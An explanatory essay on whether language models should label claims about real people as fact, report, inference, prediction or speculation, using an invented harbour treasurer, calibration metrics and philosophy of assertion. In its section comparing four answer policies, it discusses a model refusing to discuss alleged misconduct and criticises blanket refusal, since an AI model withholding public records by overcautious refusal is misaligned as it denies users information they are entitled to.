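# Should language models distinguish stating facts about people from predicting them?

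## Kinds of claim about a person, and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many of the questions are about real people, and the answers mix claims with very different support. One sentence may restate a public record, while the next repeats an accusation or predicts a future event. The kind of support a claim has is its *epistemic status*. *Marking* a claim means showing that status in the answer, through wording, a number, a label or a cited source. Whether models should mark their claims about people is partly a question about evidence and statistics and partly one about law, since a false statement about a named person can harm that person.

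### Five sentences about one person

Oda Brennick does not exist. Suppose that she is the elected treasurer of the harbour authority in Saltmere, an equally invented town, and that someone asks a model about her. The answer might contain any of these sentences:

1. Brennick took office as treasurer in March 2023.
2. A former colleague says Brennick steered a dredging contract to her cousin.
3. Brennick wrote the unsigned budget memo that leaked in June 2025.
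4. Brennick will stand for a second term in 2027.
5. Brennick could be hoping for a seat in parliament.

The authority's minutes record the date Brennick took office, and nobody disputes it. The sentence about March 2023 is therefore an *established fact*, a claim about the past or present that a reliable source states outright. Anyone who presents such a claim as true makes an *assertion*, and a listener may fairly ask what it is based on. An established fact can still turn out to be false, because minutes can contain mistakes.

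The sentence about the dredging contract is a *report*, which conveys what a source says about a person without vouching for it. It is true if the colleague made the accusation, whatever happened with the contract. Without its first four words, the sentence would assert wrongdoing. Models sometimes confuse whether someone made a claim with whether the claim is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) covers eighteen verbs for expressing belief and describes a failure in which a model, asked whether a user believes something, checks whether it is true and overrides the user's stated belief. If the accusation looks false, a model with the same fault might deny that the colleague accused Brennick.

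An *inference* is a conclusion about a person's past or present that is drawn from other evidence and not found in a source. If no source names the author of a memo, but its phrasing matches memos that Brennick signed and the file carries her login, the conclusion that she wrote it is an inference. That conclusion is already true or false, and a confession or a server log could show which.

The sentence about 2027 is a *prediction* (or forecast), a claim about what a person will do or what will happen to them. Nothing can settle it yet, but evidence can still bear on it, such as Brennick's fundraising or the share of past Saltmere treasurers who sought a second term. That share is a *base rate*, which is how common an outcome is in the group used for comparison.

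The remark about parliament is *speculation*. It raises a possibility without enough evidence to say how likely it is. The word "could" admits as much, and so works as a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment. The memo sentence has no hedge. It has the same flat past tense as the sentence about taking office, so a reader cannot see that one rests on official minutes and the other on a resemblance between documents. (Claims about character or motive, such as "Brennick is corrupt", fit these definitions less neatly and need tests of their own.)

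### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines a language model in the strict sense as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the function again on the longer text (*On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2025).

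Given the words "Brennick took office as treasurer in", the function might return a probability of 0.6 for "March", 0.2 for "January" and small probabilities for everything else. The program draws one of these, perhaps "March", appends it and goes on to the year. It follows the same steps for "Brennick will stand for a second term in". If a system searches the web first, it adds the pages it finds to the text that the function reads, and the loop then runs as before.

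Training does not add the missing distinction either, at least in the first stage, *pretraining*. There the developer adjusts the model's parameters, step by step, to reduce the quantity

−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where the term after the sum sign is the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that did in fact come next. The sum falls when real text becomes less surprising to the model. It contains no term for whether the text was true, or for how its writer knew. Minutes, novels and gossip all enter in the same way. Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the point with a pair of prompts. One asks for the first person to walk on the Moon, and the other for the place to which Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring. The model completes both by the same operation, although "Neil Armstrong" is a fact about the world and "the Shire"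 a fact about a novel.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, consider the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and the completion "Sweden". A model may give this answer because it has stored where Lindgren was born, or only because it tends to place people with Swedish-sounding names in Sweden. The researchers examined 1,209 correct completions from GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. They judged that 510 probably rested on such shortcuts and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They also gave models made-up names, about which there was nothing to recall, and collected thousands of completions that stayed among the model's top three choices under at least five rewordings of the question. A consistent answer is therefore poor evidence of recall, though the researchers could partly distinguish these cases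 by examining activity inside the models.

The loop returns a token and its probability, but no record of whether the token came from stored knowledge or a plausible pattern. Any marking of that difference has to come from further training or from a check outside the loop. This limitation does not show that models merely string words together, since people also utter one word at a time. Williamson's own counterexample is a missing symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook, which a reader can fill in with near certainty only by following the geometry. Shanahan has likewise disowned the reading of the 2022 paper on which a model is "just" a next-token predictor.

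A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, for example when it fills a gap in its information from a pattern without saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a different wrong title. The paper's definition covers only plausible falsehoods, but the one used here also includes unsupported statements that happen to be true, such as a correctly guessed birthday for Brennick. A failed forecast is not a hallucination if the answer presented it as a forecast.

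Kalai and colleagues also explain which people models are most likely to get wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training data. Their theorem implies, roughly, that a model fresh from pretraining will err on at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's date of birth appears constantly, and large models rarely get it wrong, but a local treasurer's may appear only once, in a newsletter. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. A finished product can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

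### Two senses of "prediction"

Engineers use the word "prediction" for any output of a model. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model "predicts" whether an email is spam and whether a patient has a disease, which are both questions about the present. A model also "predicts" whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, which is a forecast in the everyday sense. Saynova and colleagues call the output "Sweden" a prediction, although Lindgren's birthplace is a fact about the past.

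In the engineers' sense, every token in "Brennick took office as treasurer in March 2023" is a prediction. That sense describes how the program produced the words. A reader who wants to know whether Brennick has already done something is asking about the claim, so it is still useful to mark some of a model's statements as predictions. "Inference" can cause similar confusion. For a language model, the glossary uses it to mean running the trained model on a prompt, so even a verbatim quotation from the minutes is produced by "inference".

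### Kind and degree

A marker on a claim can show what kind of claim it is or how confident the speaker is, and the two vary independently. If Brennick filed her nomination papers this morning, "Brennick will stand for a second term" is close to certain, but it is still a prediction because she could withdraw. The claim that she wrote the memo is about the past, but it may be only slightly more likely than not to be true. If a model put "probably" in front of both claims, readers would know roughly how confident it was but not which claim was a prediction. Labeling a claim "prediction" identifies its kind but leaves out the model's confidence.

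US intelligence analysts must also make this separation. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which heads the US intelligence agencies, requires them to distinguish the information they started from, their assumptions and their judgments. It also defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Analysts must separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that estimate, and may not state both in one sentence. This distinction matters because a 50% chance that Brennick wins may rest on ten good polls or on no information at all. The directive is coarser than the five kinds above in one respect, since it counts both a conclusion about who wrote a memo and a forecast of an election as judgments.

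Everyday English only loosely separates the kind of claim from the degree of confidence in it. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) proposes that "I am 80% sure" suits matters one could in principle know, while "there is an 80% chance" suits outcomes that seem partly random. If the claim is that someone will finish a project on time, the first wording suggests that the speaker has pictured the steps, and the second that the speaker is going by past performance. In 965 statements of uncertainty from the *New York Times* of 2008 and 2009, writers and speakers used likelihood wording ("chance", "likely") for 71% of future events, 45% of past events and 46% of current ones, so a reader who took such wording as a sign of the future would often be wrong. The choice of wording also varied with the degree of confidence. Students asked to pick the more natural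 template and fill in the number entered 74.7% on average if they picked "sure" and 53.2% if they picked "chance". A model that needs to convey which kind of claim it is making should therefore do so explicitly.

### Calibration, calibration error and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often claims at that confidence are true. The standard example is a weather forecaster. A weak test only compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The statistician Philip Dawid's stricter test, which Kalai and colleagues recount, checks each forecast level separately. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

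Suppose a model makes ten claims about Brennick and her colleagues, with a stated confidence of 80% in each, and six turn out to be true. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

With claims at many levels, an auditor sorts them into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps. This gives the *expected calibration error*, for which Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, give the usual formula:

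ECE = Σ over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true − mean stated confidence|.

The ten claims, made at 80% confidence with six true, fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error is 0.20. Suppose we add ten more at 60% confidence, of which eight are true. Average confidence and accuracy over the twenty are now both 70%, so the claims pass the forecaster's weak test. The expected calibration error is still 0.20, because it uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in the other.

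The *Brier score* grades claims one at a time. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. For the original ten claims:

| Outcome | Claims | Squared error each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.24 |
| False | 4 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 2.56 |
| All | 10 | | 2.80 |

Dividing 2.80 by ten gives an average score of 0.28. Lower is better, so the confident figures did worse than putting 50% on everything, which would have scored 0.25. Stating 60% would have scored 0.24.

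No other single figure would have scored better than 60%. If a claim has a true probability q and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, a grading method under which honesty gives the best expected score.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish true claims from false ones, as when it assigns 60% to each of ten claims and six are true. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually as the probability that a correct answer carries higher confidence than an incorrect one. Ten claims are also very few for judging calibration, since a perfectly calibrated source that states 80% confidence in each will still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Both measures require a numerical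 confidence and a known outcome. Speculation comes without a number, a prediction has no outcome until its date arrives, and a report could be scored on whether the source said it or on whether it is true.

How well a confidence score is calibrated depends a good deal on how it is obtained. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen option was the best-calibrated measure, and a percentage the model wrote out on request was the worst. But an answer about Brennick is free prose. When the team removed the answer options and tested a few of the models on open questions, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.537, slightly worse than the 0.490 for confidence inferred from the model's hedges. In prose, a high token probability largely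 reflects fluent wording, so a model can give a very high probability to each word of "Brennick wrote the memo" because the sentence is good English.

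## Arguments for and against marking the difference

If a speaker says "Brennick took office in March 2023", a listener may ask "How do you know?", and the speaker should be able to answer. The question seems out of place if the speaker said only "I predict that Brennick will stand again", because the speaker has not claimed to know. Many philosophers of language explain this contrast by supposing that assertion and prediction have different rules. If they are right, a model that states both claims in the same unqualified form misleads its reader about one of them, even when both turn out to be true.

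### The rules for asserting and predicting

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known rule for assertion in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which is that one may assert something only if one knows it. A statement that breaks the rule is still an assertion. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, compares this to a basketball player who breaks the rule against traveling but is still playing basketball. A speaker who asserts something without knowing it can be criticized precisely because the statement was an assertion.

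The evidence for the rule is mostly that some statements sound wrong. "She won, but I don't know that she did" is absurd, although both halves could be true together. On the usual view, someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery also may not say flatly that it will lose, however long the odds. The same applies to people, because a base rate is the same kind of statistical evidence. If nine in ten past treasurers of Saltmere had sought a second term, that figure alone would not entitle anyone to state that Brennick will. Some philosophers do not share the intuition about lotteries, and others, as Ninan (2022) points out in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future*, would require justified belief rather than knowledge. The case for marking the difference still holds under that weaker rule, because a birthplace guessed from a surname is hardly a justified belief.

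Predicting something requires less of a speaker than asserting it. According to Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy Predictions and Proper Expectations*, one may predict something if and only if one properly expects it, which means that one thinks it more likely than not and one's evidence supports this. They place this rule on a scale where a guess requires no evidence, a prediction requires some, an assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires the speaker to know that they know. Speakers earn more credit for being right as they move up the scale, but they also risk more.

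Cariani slightly loosens the rule for predictions, allowing someone to predict that Spain will win the World Cup while thinking it probably won't, as long as no other team has a better chance. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "predict" how likely an outcome is, so an answer that predicts the winner of a five-way election should also give a probability.

### Whether the difference survives Benton's argument

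Matthew Weiner offered an apparent counterexample to the knowledge rule. Captain Jack Aubrey, who has watched French ships manoeuvre all day, tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." Aubrey does not know this, yet the remark seems proper. If Weiner is right, flat statements about the future already count as predictions, and a model could write "Brennick will stand for a second term" without knowing it and with no marker beyond the future tense.

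Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, rejects the example as evidence that predictions don't require knowledge. If Aubrey added "but I don't know that they will", the result would sound as bad as the sentence about the woman who won. Pullings may also ask Aubrey how he knows, as he does in Weiner's own telling, where Aubrey replies that he doesn't know, but "my prediction is that they will". Benton reads the new wording as a retreat from the first claim, which makes sense only if that claim required knowledge. On this view, people tolerate flat predictions in emergencies because everyone can see that nobody knows and that somebody has to decide.

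Stating and predicting therefore still differ, but the difference is between "Brennick will stand" and "I predict that Brennick will stand", not between the present and future tenses. Cariani finds that sentences like the first behave like assertions in every test, while "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" is good English. This strengthens the case for marking predictions. If the future tense by itself lowered the standard for assertion, readers could allow for that without help. Since it doesn't, a model that makes an unmarked forecast implies that it has more support than it does, and a question about a treasurer's career is rarely urgent enough to excuse that.

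Benton and Turri accept that a question can mark its answer as a prediction. Someone asked "Whom do you predict will win the next election?" may answer "Obama will win" and be taken to predict. A model answering such a question need not label every sentence, though its sentences are no longer marked as predictions if a user pastes them elsewhere without the question. People can also know things about the future, and Besson and Hattiangadi argue in *Assertion and the Future* that ordinary practice applies the knowledge rule to assertions about it too. In one of Ninan's cases, a woman checks the forecast on her phone and tells a friend that it is going to rain tomorrow. He could fairly ask how she knows, and she could cite the forecast. Similarly, a model with access to the harbour authority's calendar may state that the authority will meet on Tuesday.

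Ninan's main puzzle arises once the predicted date has passed. Andy, a private chef, knows what his employer Beth likes, and on Friday afternoon he says of a new dish, "Beth will enjoy this when she eats it." By Saturday morning he has heard nothing more, so his evidence is the same, but it would be odd for him to say that she enjoyed it. He should say that she probably did. Ninan's explanation is that we may ignore the chance of an abnormal turn of events only while the events are in the future, so Andy loses knowledge merely because time passes. (Rival accounts attribute the difference to the meaning of "will", or to the past tense suggesting direct evidence.) This problem arises constantly with language models, because people go on using them after their training data ends. A model trained on articles from 2026 that call Brennick's candidacy certain should not state in 2028 that she stood.

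Cariani also counts some claims about the past as predictions. If Simona took a test at nine this morning and her friends have not heard the result, one of them can say "I predict that she passed." In this report's terms, that is an inference, because the result already exists. Cariani counts it as a prediction because the shared evidence leaves the matter open and decisive evidence may still arrive. The claim that Brennick wrote the leaked memo has the same features, so it needs a marker too.

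### Whether a model asserts anything

All these rules were made for people. If a model cannot assert anything, it might seem to break none of them by presenting a guess as a fact.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an asserter: its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first requirement. One that its developer has further trained for correctness may meet it, but still cannot be sanctioned. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, divide sanction into three parts: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the need for the third part with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people have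 pressed a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to its reputation, in a way, but it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests either.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment that anyone could hold it responsible for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go furthest in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

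Williams and Bayne classify chatbots as proto-asserters, speakers that do something close to asserting without fully doing it. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is also a proto-asserter. She comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may understand little about the rules of assertion and has no reputation to protect. Chatbots defend their statements when challenged and often retract them. They also appear to switch between modes of speech. People complain of hallucination when a chatbot invents a biography but not when it writes a short story they asked for, which makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others do not.

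Whether models should mark the difference depends little on whether their statements count as assertions. A reader who takes "Brennick wrote the memo" as an assertion forms the same belief about Brennick whether or not a philosopher would call it one. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, gives a further reason to demand checkable grounds however that question is settled. A journalist who gets Brennick wrong is an identifiable person who can be held accountable afterwards through corrections, lawsuits and loss of reputation. A chatbot's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it, so the grounds have to come with the verdict.

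Williams and Bayne doubt that a company can stand behind what its general-purpose chatbot says in the way a police department stands behind the fines its automated system issues, since no person or firm has endorsed each thing the chatbot produces. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also concludes that treating chatbots as someone's proxy leaves a gap in responsibility. So the weaker the case that a model asserts things, the more its readers need to see what each sentence is based on.

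Another argument appeals to consistency. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) concerns what AI systems output about their own inner states, but its principle applies more generally. People who treat a system's outputs as assertions cannot exempt chosen subjects from the norms of assertion. If a developer invites users to rely on its model for an official's dates of office, it can hardly dismiss as mere text a claim about a bribe in the next sentence.

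### What the person described stands to lose

If a model gives the wrong date for Brennick's appointment, she can point to the minutes. If it states that she will be convicted of fraud within two years, she can deny it but can't refute it until the two years are up, and by then she may have lost an election over it. If the answer marks the claim as a prediction and gives its basis, she can at least challenge that basis now, for example by showing that the comparison group is unsuitable or a figure is outdated.

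Brennick also has a say in the outcome, because she decides whether to stand again, and a flat "will" presents her choice as if she had already made it. In *The Modal Future*, Cariani imagines two fair coins, one that someone is about to flip and one that President Kennedy flipped in 1961 without noting how it landed. A confidence of about 50% in heads suits both, but someone could still try to rig the first toss, while nobody can now rig the second. Brennick has more control over her choice than a bystander has over the coming toss. Cariani argues that the language of the future reflects asymmetries of this kind, and that "the water will boil" has more in common with "the water would have boiled if you had turned on the stove" than with a statement about the past.

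People can object to being treated as statistics even when the statistics are accurate. Suppose data show that treasurers with large private debts misuse funds more often than other treasurers, and that Brennick, a treasurer, has such debts. The prediction "Brennick will misuse funds" would then be an accusation against her based on what other people did. The rate is still evidence, and an auditor deciding which accounts to examine might reasonably want it. An answer can include the rate as a fact about the group without predicting what Brennick will do.

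Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), hold that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if nobody acts on it. In one of their cases, someone spills a drink on the sleeve of a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for months. When he gets home, his wife smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but she seems to owe him an apology. Basu and Schroeder explain this by arguing that a belief requires more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs can wrong people in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*. A critic can argue that the wife's fault was in how she acted, for example in not asking him, and that nobody is obliged to misread the evidence for another person's sake.

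The critic's position has considerable merit, but it doesn't excuse a model that tells a user Brennick will steal. Whatever one thinks about private beliefs, saying this is an act with effects in the world. If Basu and Schroeder are right, the answer also spreads a belief that wrongs her, possibly to thousands of users who have never met her.

### Four objections

Engineers may object that everything a model produces is a prediction. Although they use "prediction" in a different sense, the objection matters because a model generates the label "established fact" the same way it generates the claim, one token at a time. The model could therefore attach the label to a claim it made up, and readers would trust that claim more than if it had no label.

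The double meaning itself does no harm. Cariani separates the act of predicting, which has an agent and answers to norms, from the predictions of a theory, which are propositions that follow from it. Special relativity predicts that a clock on a fast rocket will run slow, but the norms for acts of predicting don't apply to the theory. Calling a sentence an "output" in the engineers' sense doesn't settle what it claims about Brennick. The worry about false labels is more serious, but anyone can check such a label by seeing whether the minutes give the date. That worry is a reason to test the labels before relying on them, and to base them on a search of the record instead of the model's fluency.

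A second worry is that marking lets an accusation pass as a mere guess. "Brennick is probably taking bribes" does most of the damage that "Brennick is taking bribes" would do, and the "probably" gives the developer an excuse. Jülich develops this point with an invented case in which a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary who leased out public oil reserves on generous terms has behaved corruptly. An ordinary system might reply "It is likely that …", and Jülich objects that such an answer can work as a verdict even though nobody has yet shown that the secretary was paid for the leases.

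Jülich would have the chatbot split the charge into five claims: that the secretary held office, that he awarded the leases, that their terms were below market value, that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and that he received it in exchange for the leases. At first, only the first two are on record. Partial documents show a benefit of between $300,000 and $800,000, which may or may not reach the threshold, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined" and list what is missing. Later, a congressional committee finds that there was an exchange, and fuller records show a benefit of between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may now assert the charge and cite its grounds, though a citizen who accepts all of them can still ask who chose $500,000. To deny the charge, the chatbot would need evidence that rules out corruption, not just a lack of proof.

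The objection is right that a marker does not justify an accusation. Benton and Turri's rule already requires evidence that favours the claim, so an answer should not include bare speculation that Brennick takes bribes, whatever its label. Where there is evidence, Jülich's list of parts shows the reader how much of the charge it supports, which "probably" cannot do. But Jülich's rule is too strict as a general policy. It suits charges that can be divided into elements using public standards, and Jülich admits that the checking may be expensive. It also works poorly for forecasts. No committee can certify what Brennick will freely decide next year, so the answer to nearly every question about her plans would be "Undetermined", even when the evidence clearly favours one outcome.

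Another objection is that constant hedging makes answers useless. A short biography may contain twenty claims. Qualifying each one makes it tiresome to read, and if the qualifications never vary, readers can't tell which claims to doubt. But marking the difference does not require hedging every claim. Benton and Turri propose that a speaker should perform "the strongest assertive that your evidence permits (and no stronger)". By that rule, "Brennick probably took office in March 2023" is a mistake when the minutes are available, just as an unhedged claim about the memo would be. Cariani points out that such a rule lapses where speakers are not fully cooperating, as in court, where a witness need not volunteer everything. It does hold when someone asks an assistant for information, because that setting is cooperative. Most sentences in the biography would then carry no hedge, and the few that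 did would stand out. Whether readers understand a given hedge as intended has to be tested by experiment.

The last objection is that models should refuse to make predictions about private people. A private person has little public record, so a forecast about them comes almost entirely from base rates. They will probably never see it, and they have no platform to reply from. The user may be an employer, a landlord or a former partner. If a landlord reads that an applicant will probably miss her rent, marking the claim as a prediction does little for her, because he can turn her away as easily on a prediction as on a fact.

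The objection succeeds in cases like hers, where a model should decline, but it does not support a total ban. Andy's forecast about Beth's dinner concerned a private person and harmed nobody, and people reasonably ask for help in guessing whether a brother will like a present. A ban on predictions alone would also not cover "She has probably missed rent before", an inference that does the same damage. And to refuse forecasts selectively, a model must be able to recognise them, which marking also requires. Otherwise it will either withhold harmless records, such as an electrician's licence, or allow any forecast worded as a plain statement.

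### One question under four policies

Suppose a user asks, "Did Oda Brennick steer the dredging contract to her cousin, and will she lose her post over it?" In this invented case, the minutes show that the contract went to her cousin's firm. A former colleague told the local paper that Brennick steered it there. A search finds no inquiry and no further evidence.

| Policy | Answer | Main weakness |
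|---|---|---|
| State plainly | Yes, she steered it to her cousin, and she will lose her post. | It turns an allegation into a fact and a guess into a certainty. |
| Mark each claim | The contract went to her cousin's firm, according to the minutes. That she steered it there is one former colleague's allegation, and I found nothing that confirms it or rules it out. With no inquiry on record, there is too little evidence to forecast whether she will lose her post. | It is long, and it misleads if the model sorts a claim wrongly. |
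| Attribute to sources | The minutes record an award to her cousin's firm. A former colleague told the local paper that she steered it there. | It spreads the allegation without weighing it, and leaves out her future. |
| Refuse | I can't discuss alleged misconduct by a named person. | It withholds the public record along with the rumour. |

The plain answer would be acceptable if every part of it were known. Here only the award is, and the reader cannot tell.

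Attribution is the most attractive alternative, because each sentence is true if the source said what the model reports. But the model still chooses the sources, and an authentic quotation can be irrelevant. In Jülich's example, a sound committee report might concern a different lease awarded by the same official. Readers may not notice. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer. Attribution also doesn't settle whether a forecast is right. "A columnist expects her to resign" is a true report about the columnist, but a user learns very little from it about how likely she is to resign.

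Refusal avoids false statements about Brennick, but the user can't tell whether the evidence is missing, conflicting or off limits. Jülich's version of abstention is better on this point because the system has to give its reason. A refusal can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If the system says "I can't discuss alleged misconduct", a user who hadn't heard of any allegation learns that there is one.

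The marked answer is the best of the four, and it uses parts of the others. It states the award as fact, attributes the accusation and makes no forecast, and the reader can see the reason for each choice. Developers' written rules and defamation law may still restrict what a model can repeat, since even an accurate report of an accusation is not legally safe everywhere. For a private person with no public role, the right answer might go no further than the minutes, or it might be better not to answer.

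## Sorting a claim before it is stated

A marked answer misleads its reader if the model has sorted a claim wrongly, so the sorting has to come before the wording. Five questions, asked in this order, will sort most claims about a person:

1. Is there a source?
2. Does the source state the thing itself, or report someone else's claim?
3. Is the source about this person or a namesake?
4. Does the claim concern the past, the present or the future?
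5. Could someone check it now, later or never?

A model has to split a sentence into separate claims before sorting them, because the evidence for each may differ. For example, "Brennick signed the contract and hid her interest in it" contains one claim about a signature and another about concealment.

A source is a document that a reader could open. Whether a model can rely on what it absorbed in training is a separate problem. A claim without a source can't be an established fact or a report. It may be an inference or a prediction if other evidence supports it, and the model should be able to name that evidence. Without such evidence, the claim is speculation, and the model should leave it out if it is also an accusation. People have gone to court over such accusations. In 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's statements that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot.

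When a newspaper writes "the treasurer signed the contract", it vouches that she signed it. If it writes that a former colleague accuses her of favouritism, it vouches only that the colleague made the accusation, and the claim is a report. The answer should then name both the colleague and the newspaper. The colleague is still the only witness, even if ten websites repeat the article.

The check for namesakes comes after these because a model needs a document before it can compare details. The job, the town or the dates should match as well as the name. If they don't, the model should drop the claim, however good the source is.

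How a claim is sorted depends on when the event that would make it true takes place, and grammatical tense is a poor guide to that. If the event has already happened, the claim is at most an established fact when a reliable source states it, and at most an inference otherwise. If the event is still to come, the claim is at most a prediction, even when the source sounds certain.

Asking when a claim could be checked rarely changes how the model should classify it, but it determines what the model should do next. If the claim can be checked now, the model should check it before answering. If it can only be checked later, the model should say what will settle it and when. Nobody may ever establish why Brennick wanted to be treasurer, so the model can report the reason she gave but shouldn't assert a motive.

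### Eight sentences about one treasurer

Suppose that prosecutors in the invented town of Saltmere have now taken up the dredging contract, and that a model has found five documents:

- The harbour authority's minutes show that Oda Brennick signed the contract in February 2025. A month earlier she attended a meeting at which the clerk read out the names of the firm's owners, including her cousin's.
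- A court list shows that prosecutors have charged "Oda Brennick, treasurer, Saltmere" with failing to declare an interest, with a hearing on 12 January.
- Under the authority's rules, an officer convicted of that offence loses her post.
- In the local paper, two of the seven board members say they expect her to resign.
- A court report from another county records a fine for drink-driving in 2019 for "O. Brennick, lorry driver".

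| Draft sentence | Verdict | Reason | What the model can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennick signed the dredging contract in February 2025. | Established fact | The minutes record it, along with her post. | The same sentence. |
| Brennick hid her interest in the contract. | Report | The court list shows a charge, not an offence. | Prosecutors have charged Brennick with failing to declare an interest. |
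| Brennick paid a fine for drink-driving in 2019. | Leave out | The job and the county belong to someone else. | Nothing. |
| Brennick knew that her cousin owned part of the firm. | Inference | No document states it, but she was at the meeting. | She probably knew, since she attended the meeting at which the clerk named the owners. |
| The court will hear her case on 12 January. | Prediction, close to certain | The listing is a fact, but courts postpone hearings. | The court has listed her case for 12 January. |
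| Brennick is expected to resign. | Report of a prediction | Two board members expect it. | Two of the seven board members say they expect her to resign. |
| Brennick will lose her post, because the rules remove convicted officers. | Prediction resting on a fact | The rule exists, but no court has convicted her. | If a court convicts her, the rules remove her from office. |
| Brennick is dangerous. | Speculation | It contains a forecast of harm, and no document bears on it. | Nothing. |

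The court list proves that prosecutors charged Brennick but leaves open what Brennick did. Because the list is such a good source, the step from "charged" to "committed" is easy to miss. A model that notes only that a claim "has a court source" will attach that source to the wrong claim. The model also needs to look for the outcome of the case each time, because after an acquittal "prosecutors have charged Brennick" would still be true but badly misleading.

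"Is expected to resign" leaves out who expects it. The phrase combines a claim about the present, that somebody expects Brennick to resign, with a forecast of what she will do. If the sentence names the people who expect it, readers can easily check the present claim and consider whether those people are her rivals. If the model can't find out who they are, it should drop the sentence. To make its own forecast, the model would need separate evidence, such as how many treasurers facing similar charges have resigned.

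The sentence about the rules is persuasive because the rule is certain, but its conclusion also depends on whether she is convicted. Suppose she has a 40% chance of being convicted, in which case she is certain to lose her post, and a 10% chance of losing it if she is not convicted. Her overall chance of losing it is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%. A model that cannot estimate the chance of a conviction should state the rule and its condition without predicting whether she will lose her post.

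A person can be dangerous and never hurt anyone, just as a glass can be fragile and never break, so no outcome clearly refutes the claim that someone is dangerous. The claim becomes a proper prediction only when it specifies the harm and a period. For someone with two convictions for assault, an answer can state the convictions as facts and put any forecast in a separate sentence that names its comparison group. "Corrupt" mostly describes what a person has done, while "unreliable" describes past conduct and also predicts future conduct. A model can sort claims that use such words by asking which acts would make the word true, and then whether the claim about each act is a fact or a prediction.

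### How analysts, police and Wikipedia editors do it

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the *Analytic Standards* of the US intelligence office ODNI, distinguishes *assumptions* from information and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that an analyst uses to frame or support an argument, a category that the five questions lack. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In Brennick's case, the information is that she attended the meeting, the judgment is that she knew who owned the firm, and the assumption is that she was in the room when the clerk read out the names. Analysts should also name *indicators*, findings that would change their judgment, such as a note that she left early. A model could usefully add assumptions and indicators to any inference about a person.

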